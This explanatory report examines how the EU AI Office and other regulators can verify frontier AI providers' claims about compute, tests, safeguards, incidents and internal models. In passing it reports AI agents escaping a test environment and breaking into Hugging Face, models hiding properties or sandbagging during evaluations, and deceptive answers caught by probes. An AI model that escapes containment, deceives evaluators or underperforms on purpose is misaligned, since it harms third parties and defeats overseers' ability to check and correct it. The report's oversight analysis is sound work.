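# Binding commitments to oversee frontier AI and regulators' capacity to verify compliance

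## What it means to commit to oversight and to verify

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems companies build on them. For years the companies that make these models decided for themselves how to test them and what to publish. Several governments have now passed laws to supervise that work, and the main example is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has had the power to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people in late July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). In June the Commission put the figure at "over 40", according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's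 AI Office*.

Whether forty people are too few depends on what the law commits them to check and whether anyone knows how to check it. An authority's verification gap is the difference between what it has committed to check and what it can check.

### The basic terms

Under *Article 3*, the European Commission's published text of the Act's definitions, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers. American laws use the word "developer" instead.

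The Act's category for frontier models, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, instead defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model that crossed the Act's computing threshold in 2024 stays above it even after falling two years behind newer models, when it would no longer meet the paper's definition.

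Brundage and colleagues also distinguish between evaluation, verification and auditing, which people tend to confuse. An evaluation measures something about a model or a company, such as how often the model can write a working cyberattack. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's records, practices and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or whether the company meets a stated standard. A company that tests its own model is doing an evaluation, which doesn't verify anything for outsiders.

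### Receiving a report and checking it

Suppose a provider reports that its new model was tested for dangerous capabilities and could not break into a simulated company network. Once the regulator receives and files the report, the provider has met its duty to document, but the regulator has so far learned only what the provider claims.

To verify the claim, the official would first have to establish that the tested model is the one on sale, since companies keep changing both their models and the software around them. The official would also have to check how much effort went into the test. A model that succeeds on 5% of tries would still score zero on a test of twenty tasks, with one try at each, about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20, if the tries are independent). With 200 tries, the chance of scoring zero falls below one in 20,000. A real attacker has no reason to stop at twenty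 tries, and better tools or more skilful prompting might raise the 5%. So the official needs the test's logs and settings, and preferably a second run by someone who does not work for the provider.

Even the second run can mislead, because a model that hides a property during testing can leave the same record of outputs as a model that never had it, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They restrict the point to high-stakes claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. They consider ordinary testing sufficient for showing that a capability is present or for putting bounds on bias.

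Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose that these were choices. An official could confirm every number in a provider's report and still not know whether the test was sensible.

The Commission first formally used its new powers in late August 2026, when it requested documents and answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary tool, which the AI Office may follow with an evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

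### Binding law and voluntary arrangements

A binding commitment is set in law, with a date and a responsible body, whereas a voluntary one lasts only as long as the parties want it to.

| Arrangement | Footing | If a company declines to take part |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding: EU regulation | The Commission can demand documents and access, and fine the provider |
| California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI | Binding: state statutes | The developer breaks state law |
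| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary: companies' signatures | No legal penalty follows |
| UK AI Security Institute's testing | Voluntary: agreements with companies | The institute has to do without access |

The White House Accord is an agreement between President Trump and six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit, reporting the signing in September 2026, described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release.

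Through voluntary access, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. The AI Office, however, struggled for part of 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as The Next Web reported just before the new powers took effect.

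Some arrangements combine voluntary and binding commitments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with their legal duties. Meta has not signed the Code but is still bound by those duties.

Binding law can also place stricter duties on AI providers than on the regulator. In the EU, providers of the most capable models must test them and reduce their risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, however, the AI Office "may" conduct evaluations, and it may do so to check compliance only where the documents have proved insufficient. The article therefore does not commit the EU to evaluating frontier models.

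### Four things a regulator can lack

A regulator may be unable to verify a claim because it lacks the legal authority to ask, access to the model, the resources to do the work, or a method that can test the claim.

For a full year, the EU lacked the legal authority to enforce AI providers' duties, a gap that a larger budget could not have shortened. Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

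Seth and Sankarapu rank access to a model on a five-step scale: sending it prompts and reading its answers, seeing documents, partial access to its internals, full access to its internals, and what they call state-embedded access. For each law or framework, they compare the level of access assumed in the evidence it accepts (A) with the level that independent testers can routinely get (V). Where V is lower than A, outsiders cannot check what the law assumes. They examined seven laws and frameworks closely, and each had at least one claim for which V was lower than A. However, V is based on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, so it leaves out the Commission's new power to demand access.

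Resources are staff, money, computing power and time. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the outside report. According to the law scholar Kevin Frazier, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of computing credits supplied by OpenAI, the company they were investigating. By his account, the investigation was short of both resources and access.

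A missing method is harder to see from outside than a lack of powers or staff, because a regulator can have all the powers and staff it needs and still be unable to tell whether a company has complied. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and current audits reach only the first level at best. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues write that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

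More money directly fixes only a shortage of resources, by letting an agency hire people and rent computers. Authority requires legislation, and access requires a legal demand or a company's consent. A valid method requires research, which money can speed up, though no one can predict when it will succeed. A legislature that responds to every oversight failure by funding more staff will therefore sometimes pay for people who have no valid method to use.

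The shortfalls worsen one another. Von Knebel's policy brief on how regulators acquire knowledge, *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, finds that short-staffed regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee for information and sometimes for staff. Such a regulator may have adequate powers and know of adequate methods but still take the provider's word.

### Why the commitment comes first

Public incidents push legislatures to act before regulators have the means to verify compliance. Within days of the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of [the attack] from a corporate blog".

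The timing of the legislation probably matters as much. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the first draft did not cover general-purpose models, according to the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*. Generative AI then spread while the bill was still under negotiation. Lawmakers added the new models to the bill, with fixed dates for duties and enforcement, rather than leave them for another law that might have taken years.

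Another concern is that oversight will come too late. Brundage and colleagues observe that in many other industries rigorous oversight began only after major disasters, and they want AI to be an exception. Waiting for capacity before legislating could also mean waiting indefinitely, because an agency seldom gets staff positions for a task that no law has given it.

Capacity then grows only as fast as budgets and recruitment allow. The Commission told Euronews (2024) that the Union's budget for 2021 to 2027, which predates the AI Office, made no provision for additional financing. Recent job advertisements for the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*,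 reported in May 2025 that the Office's top scientific post was still empty despite dozens of applications. The Commission did not announce that it had filled the post until August 2026, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the safety unit, which would have to supervise providers, had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. A caretaker was therefore running it when providers' duties took effect in August 2025.

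### The warning of 2024 and what has changed

The science was also immature, as researchers pointed out early on. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared the tools assumed in policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the tools that existed. They found that policy had outpaced the available tools for data, computing power, models and outputs.

Two of their examples come from the AI Act. A provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, but in 2024 there was no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model, so the rule depended on providers coming forward. The Act also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but for a wide range of risks no evaluation yet existed. They also worried about staffing. In the American figures they cite, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than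 65% into companies, though those figures date from 2017, well before the present competition for staff.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues asked for research on the missing tools and for more technical staff in government, but they did not conclude that governments should wait. They also warned that badly designed registration or disclosure rules could burden research and favour large established firms without making products safer.

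Parts of that picture are out of date. Reuel, Soder and colleagues described an underdeveloped field of outside testers, but Seth and Sankarapu report that by 2026 the UK institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI had all expanded their pre-release testing of frontier models under voluntary agreements. Methods for reading a model's internal state have also advanced. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. The deception came from test scenarios, so the figures may not hold for deception that nobody set up in advance. The experiment also required access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent verifiers do not get under current laws. The obstacle to verifying this kind of claim is therefore now at least partly a lack of access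 rather than a lack of methods.

The problem with the computing threshold has proved more stubborn. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a longer catalogue that followed the first paper, list the verification of computing workloads among the unsolved problems, next to the verification of training data and of model properties. Nor has the supply of people caught up. The AI Office's unit for the most capable models is small, and the pool of independent evaluators with the skill to assess such models is "thinner still", according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

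## Working out what a law commits the regulator to check

A law on frontier AI usually mixes duties on companies, duties on the regulator, and powers that the regulator can leave unused. To tell them apart, a reader can put the same six questions to each article:

1. Who has to act: the company, the regulator or someone else?
2. From what date, or within how many days?
3. Is the verb "shall" (or "must"), which creates a duty, or "may", which creates a power?
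4. What does somebody have to establish?
5. Whose evidence will establish it?
6. What happens to a party that fails to act, or lies?

The fourth question needs care because claims that sound alike can take very different amounts of work to check. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a company has written a security policy, but confirming that nobody can steal the company's model could take months and still leave doubt.

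### Who acts under the AI Act, and from when

The Act splits enforcement between the member states and the Commission, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office.

An online overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, lists how outsiders can prompt the AI Office to act. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also send a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it can meet that deadline by deciding not to.

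The compliance deadline also depends on when the model was released. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an official examining one of these models in late 2026 may find shortcomings that do not yet break the law.

### Information, evaluation and measures

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documents that providers have to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. The provider's lawyers may send the answers, but the provider stays fully responsible if the answers are incomplete or misleading. This evidence comes from the provider itself, so although the threat of a fine gives the provider a reason to answer truthfully, the Commission still needs another source to check whether it did.

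Article 92 lets the Commission gather its own evidence. The AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so to check compliance or to investigate Union-wide systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The second ground does not depend on the provider's documents, so an official who suspects a serious danger doesn't have to go through them first. On either ground, the provider must give the Commission access when it requests it.

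The European Commission's *Article 93* deals with what happens next. The Commission may request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a risk, where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" is misleading, since ignoring one of these requests is a ground for a fine.

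Articles 53 and 54 cover duties such as documentation, copyright policy and having a representative in the EU. The first item leaves out Article 55, which sets the extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models, including testing and risk reduction. Lawfare describes the power as covering a provider's obligations in general, and a court might read it that way. But on a literal reading, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it grounds. Its other options are to fine the provider for breaching Article 55 or to restrict the model, and both are much blunter. On that reading, an AI Office that cannot carry out a convincing evaluation would also lose its most proportionate remedy.

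The AI Office can avoid the evaluation by opening a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. In this dialogue, the provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. A settlement saves the regulator from having to prove a breach, which will appeal to a small office. But someone then has to check whether the provider keeps its commitments, and Article 93 has no procedure for this. The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments, but it would first have to discover the breach.

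### What the Act requires of the regulator

The Commission had to adopt detailed rules for evaluations. Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission must hear a provider before fining it. It must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide to providers' obligations.

None of these duties involves testing a model. The AI Office would not breach Articles 91, 92 or 93 if it never evaluated a frontier model, but a provider that refused one request for access could be fined billions.

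There is a reasonable case for giving officials discretion over which models to evaluate, because they can concentrate on the few that matter most. A duty to evaluate every model would force a small unit to spread itself evenly across safe and dangerous ones, and would probably produce many shallow evaluations. The drawback of discretion is that nobody can point to a legal deadline if officials do nothing. That helps to explain the open letter, reported by Soares, in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve".

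The European Commission's public statements have mostly promised no more than the law's text does. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of Commission guidance on the August 2026 changeover, calls informal compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It says the AI Office "may" use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the danger more strongly than she promised checks. She said in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". The boldest official claim is in the guidance, which says the AI Office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs for enforcement. Nothing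 in these articles of the AI Act guarantees that capacity.

Some summaries of the EU AI Act overstate what it provides for. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 contains no such general right, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the article, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the EU among the places where oversight bodies conduct audits to ensure that companies meet safety standards. For frontier models, the Act allows the AI Office to conduct evaluations but does not require it to. Someone who read only the news coverage could easily believe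 that the EU tests every frontier model before release.

### Checking the fine caps

Secondary sources also disagree about the fines. Lawfare gives a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking the rules, and 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer an information request or denying access to a model.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets one maximum fine of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, for all four grounds: breaching the relevant provisions, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The lower 1% cap isn't in that article and was probably taken from Article 99 by mistake. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists it under Article 99, where it applies to false information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products.

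Under a 1% cap on fines for refusing access, a company hiding a serious breach could have refused and risked only a third of the maximum fine it would face if an evaluation exposed the breach. Lawfare estimates that 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, so a 1% cap would be around €3 billion. Article 101 removes that advantage at the maximum by applying the 3% cap to both. But the Commission still has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it has to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, so the fine for refusing access could still be smaller than the fine for the breach it concealed. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

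### How the Commission can look inside a model

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces that outside software uses to send prompts to a model) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles much of what that wording left open to dispute. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and under its terms it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

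The Commission's access may now extend to:

- the interfaces and source code;
- the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and from which anyone with suitable hardware can run it;
- the infrastructure on which the provider hosts the model;
- the system's internal state during an interaction, which evaluators may inspect and modify;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

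Each request must fit the purpose of the evaluation, so an official can't demand the model's weights unless the evaluation calls for them. A request may also set minimum speeds. Without them, a provider could technically comply by offering a connection so slow that a month's tests would take a year. Providers may not impose other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn which dangers they were looking for and could adjust the model before the next round.

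On paper, these powers allow nearly the highest level of access on the five-step scale that Seth and Sankarapu use, and much more than independent testers get by voluntary agreement. The shortage of legal access in the EU has therefore shrunk considerably. What the powers achieve now depends on whether the Commission requests access and has staff who know how to examine model weights.

Those people can be independent experts, whom the Commission may appoint through an open call, from a standing list, by public tender, or directly from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts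 must declare their interests and keep what they see secure and confidential. A provider may object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

In an emergency, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it makes a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning the evidence points to a breach on first examination. This is the closest thing to a power to stop a release, but officials must already know enough about the model to make that finding.

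The regulation also allows time for a slow investigation. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time spent in court.

### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

The Commission had published a draft in March 2026. Uuk (2026) gave the Future of Life Institute's response in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He supported the draft's provisions for broad access, control over logging and interim measures, and asked for seven changes.

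In his longest request, Uuk found the draft's criteria for experts weaker than those of the EU's medicines agency, which bars experts who worked for drug companies within the past three years. Research funding, free computing power and advisory posts can all compromise an evaluator, even without a contract. Yet he didn't want strict rules immediately, because so few people can do the work and many of them work for AI companies. He proposed letting people come straight from industry until August 2028, provided they cut their current ties, and tightening the rules after that. He also wanted to bar experts from taking a job with a provider for 12 months after an appointment, so that nobody would write a lenient report in the hope of being hired.

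His other requests were:

- interim measures that clearly cover models already on sale, and that remain available after proceedings open;
- confidentiality for companies that complain about the provider they depend on;
- a legal basis for periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a breach continues;
- published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence;
- evaluation periods long enough for the model's complexity;
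- access to the model both with its safeguards and without them.

The final regulation addresses some of this. Uuk had complained that experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest, and now they do. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. But the final text does not restrict later employment, set a minimum evaluation period or require results to be published. Interim measures remain limited to the period before proceedings. The rules on time limits mention periodic penalty payments, but the text sets no amounts and no grounds for imposing them. It also does not explicitly provide access to a version without safeguards, though the Commission could probably get it where the provider's employees have it.

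The lack of a duty to publish may matter most for anyone judging the EU's performance, because the public might be unable to tell whether the AI Office had evaluated a model thoroughly or not at all.

### Six claims behind the duties

An official with the right to inspect a provider still needs to know what to check. *Article 55* sets out the extra duties on systemic-risk providers. They have to test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against attack, as the Future of Life Institute's overview explains.

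The Code of Practice, which most of the large providers have signed, adds its own safety commitments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes several. Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how they manage risk, and file a detailed Model Report when they put a model on the market. They also report serious incidents and assess risks along the "entire model lifecycle". Under one measure, the signatory itself defines the levels of risk and decides which are acceptable.

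This changes the answer to the fourth question. The Commission has announced that its monitoring of signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. An official may then be checking whether a company met a standard it wrote itself, which is easier than checking whether the model is safe. But the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, so the official may still check whether the model is safe.

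Between them, these duties and the Act's notification rule produce six claims that someone would have to verify.

| Claim by the provider | Evidence needed | Access needed | Does it rest on self-declaration now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used this much computing power | Chip-hours, processing speed, amount of training data, electricity and cloud bills | Training records, the data centre, third parties' accounts | Yes |
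| Capability tests gave these results | Full logs and settings, number of tries, an independent repeat | The version tested, with and without safeguards | Mostly; some outside testers repeat tests by agreement |
| Safeguards work | Independent attempts to defeat them, records of misuse | The product as sold, its filters and monitoring | Mostly |
| The weights are secure | Attempted break-ins, access logs, site inspections | Hosting infrastructure and staff | Yes, unless the provider hires an outside tester |
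| Incident reports are complete | Internal incident logs, compared with outside reports | Internal records, complainants, whistleblowers | Largely |
| Internal use is under control | List of internal models, their permissions, usage logs | Access equal to that of employees | Yes |

The last column describes ordinary practice. The Commission can now demand much of the evidence in the second column, and each time it does, it relies a little less on the provider's word for the claim.

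### Working through the compute claim

Training compute is the best claim to examine in full because it is a single number and its use leaves physical evidence. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Frontier training needs huge amounts of it, the data centres are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

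Suppose a provider declares that it trained a model with 7.8 × 10^24 operations, safely below the threshold. It used 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. The total is:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is always well below 100%, because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the run comes to the declared 7.8 × 10^24 operations at 30% utilisation, but to 1.04 × 10^25 at 40%, which puts the model over the threshold.

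So the official could confirm every chip and every hour and still not know whether the model crossed the 10^25 threshold, because chip-hours give only the maximum compute the run could have used. If the same cluster had run for only 11 days, it could not have reached 10^25 even at full speed, and the official could stop there. For a 30-day run, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^25, so the actual total could be above or below the threshold.

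A separate calculation starts from the model. For most language models, engineers estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model trains on. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count. If this model has 100 billion parameters, the declared figure implies 13 trillion tokens, and the higher figure about 17 trillion. An official with access to the weights can count the parameters, but needs the logs of the system that fed in the data to find out how many tokens the model trained on.

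The two calculations use different records, so a false declaration must be consistent with both. A provider that understates its utilisation must also understate its tokens and alter the logs of training speed to match. The official can test those logs by having the provider restart training from a saved copy of the model for an hour on the same kind of hardware. At 30% utilisation this cluster should process about 5 million tokens a second, and at 40% about 6.7 million. If the rerun shows 6.7 million, the provider has to explain why the original run was so much slower. There may be a legitimate reason, such as repeated hardware failures, which should appear in the failure records.

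Bills from other companies help because the provider didn't write them. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run should have used around 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A bill for 15 would suggest that the provider used more chips or ran them for more days than it declared. But electricity use cannot show what the chips were computing. The UN board makes the same point about tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors, which could be added to existing hardware. These devices can verify energy use and communication patterns, but not the content of the computation.

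The hardest thing to establish is that there was no other training, which matters because the threshold applies to cumulative compute. Our hypothetical provider might have done the main run on its own cluster and then refined the model with another 3 × 10^24 operations on rented machines. All the records from the first data centre would be genuine, but the total would be 1.08 × 10^25. The UN board warns that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions to avoid checks tied to location.

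The Commission's powers only partly address this problem. Under Article 91, it can demand records from the model's provider but not from the cloud company that rented out the machines. The implementing regulation covers infrastructure used for "hosting" the model, which may not include the cluster that trained it a year earlier. The UN board describes an arrangement in which a developer would announce a large training run in advance and the cloud company would check the announcement before granting access to the machines. The Act's enforcement articles contain no equivalent.

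Chips could also be built to keep their own records, but the board reports that experts disagree sharply about how feasible this is. Optimists expect it to cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years to reach production at scale, while pessimists think hardware reliable enough for use between rival states is impossible.

This may explain why the board lists the amount of compute among the things that can be verified today or soon, while Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues listed verifying computing workloads as unsolved. An official with full records from a cooperative company could probably determine the amount of compute to within 10% or 20%, but nobody has a dependable method for a company that hides a data centre. The EU falls somewhere between these cases, since providers have to cooperate by law and face fines for lying.

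For the leading companies, precision hardly matters. A provider whose model used 5 × 10^26 operations would have to understate the figure fiftyfold to escape the threshold, and the model's abilities would expose the lie. The check matters for models near the threshold and for companies that never notify at all. Even an official who verifies the figure perfectly learns that the stricter duties apply, but very little about whether the model is dangerous.

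### Tests, safeguards, security and incidents

The evidence for capability tests and safeguards overlaps, because evaluators need to test the model both without its safeguards, to see what it can do, and with them, to see what a user could get out of it. If they test only the finished product, they may miss a dangerous ability that a filter blocks until somebody defeats it. Uuk also quotes METR's caution that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance.

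A serious attempt to break in is better evidence of a provider's security than a certificate or policy, and the Commission's access to hosting infrastructure would allow such an attempt. But each outside evaluator with access to the weights is one more person from whom someone could steal the weights, so the regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before making an appointment. An office without secure facilities might be wise not to ask for the weights, even where it has the right to.

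An official can investigate the incident reports that arrive, but needs a second source to check whether any are missing. The European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool, a general complaints tool and, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a route for companies that build on someone else's model.

With two sources, an official can also estimate how many incidents both have missed. Say a provider reports 30 incidents, outside channels bring in 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The provider has reported 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders noticed, or 60%. If it reports the rest at the same rate, there were about 50 incidents in all, and 20 are missing from its reports, including 12 that outsiders missed too. Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate fails if the two lists aren't independent,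 and they often won't be. Outsiders mostly notice incidents that are already public, which the provider has strong reason to report. Incidents that stayed inside the company may appear on neither list.

### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper use "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies use their own models to write code, analyse data and speed up AI research, often before the public can use them. Internal versions may have fewer safeguards, as with "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request. They may also be allowed to do things no customer could, such as launch training runs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test, so serious harm can start before a product goes on sale.

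The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, which includes building a model into the provider's own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't extend to systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A frontier model that a company's engineers use inside a coding tool should therefore fall under the Act if the tool is in service in the EU.

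A company could counter that an unreleased model helping its engineers is still in development, because the Act's definition leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial work goes beyond the Act's exemption for scientific research, but they call the key boundaries untested. A company could also avoid part of the question by keeping its most advanced model on servers outside the EU and giving access only to staff outside the EU.

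Even where the Act applies, officials receive less information about models used only inside the company. Model Reports, which contain the detailed test results, are due when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for internal models, regulators mainly get the high-level framework, and then a report if something goes seriously wrong. Providers also decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. A company that gives its model a little more training or one more tool each week could describe each change as immaterial, and after six months be running a model that nobody outside the company has heard about.

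California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly. Both require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter, which clearly answers most of the six questions. The answer to the fifth is weak because the evidence is the developer's own summary, without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for verifying it independently. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers some of the duties.

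Under all of these laws, a regulator can demand documents about a model only if it knows that the model exists, and for an internal model the company may be the only source of that knowledge. Whistleblowers can alert the regulator if they recognise what they have seen and are willing to risk their careers.

Computing records might also help officials detect models that a company has not declared. The UN board believes that verifiers could soon establish how a company divides its computing power between training and running models. An official with that breakdown could subtract the share used by each declared model. If a large amount were left over, the official would know that something else was running and could ask what it was.

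## What model evaluations can and cannot establish

Once officials know which model to examine, they have to find out what it can do. Evaluators choose a risk, build tasks that represent it, draw out the model's best performance, score the attempts, and infer from the scores how the model would behave outside the test. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a precise but wrong number.

In December 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two models broke into the network in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

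### From a risk to a score

The risk here is that an AI system could break into a well-defended organisation without human help. OpenAI's formal version of this risk is its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a broad goal. Someone still has to decide which systems count as hardened and how many count as "many", and those decisions can determine the result before any test begins.

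AISI spent five months building a test of this risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the administrator's password, in scrambled form, for the section that held research. AISI planted no route for the model to find. The network lacked human defenders, cloud identity services and real users, among other things, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test can therefore show officials whether a model gets through automated defences, but not whether it could do so while a security team was watching.

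Badly built tasks are common even in widely used tests. SWE-bench Pro asks models to add features to real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by software agents and experienced engineers, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that require details the instructions never mention, so correct work fails. Others have tests that check so little that half-finished work passes. Frontier models had reached 80.3%, which is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

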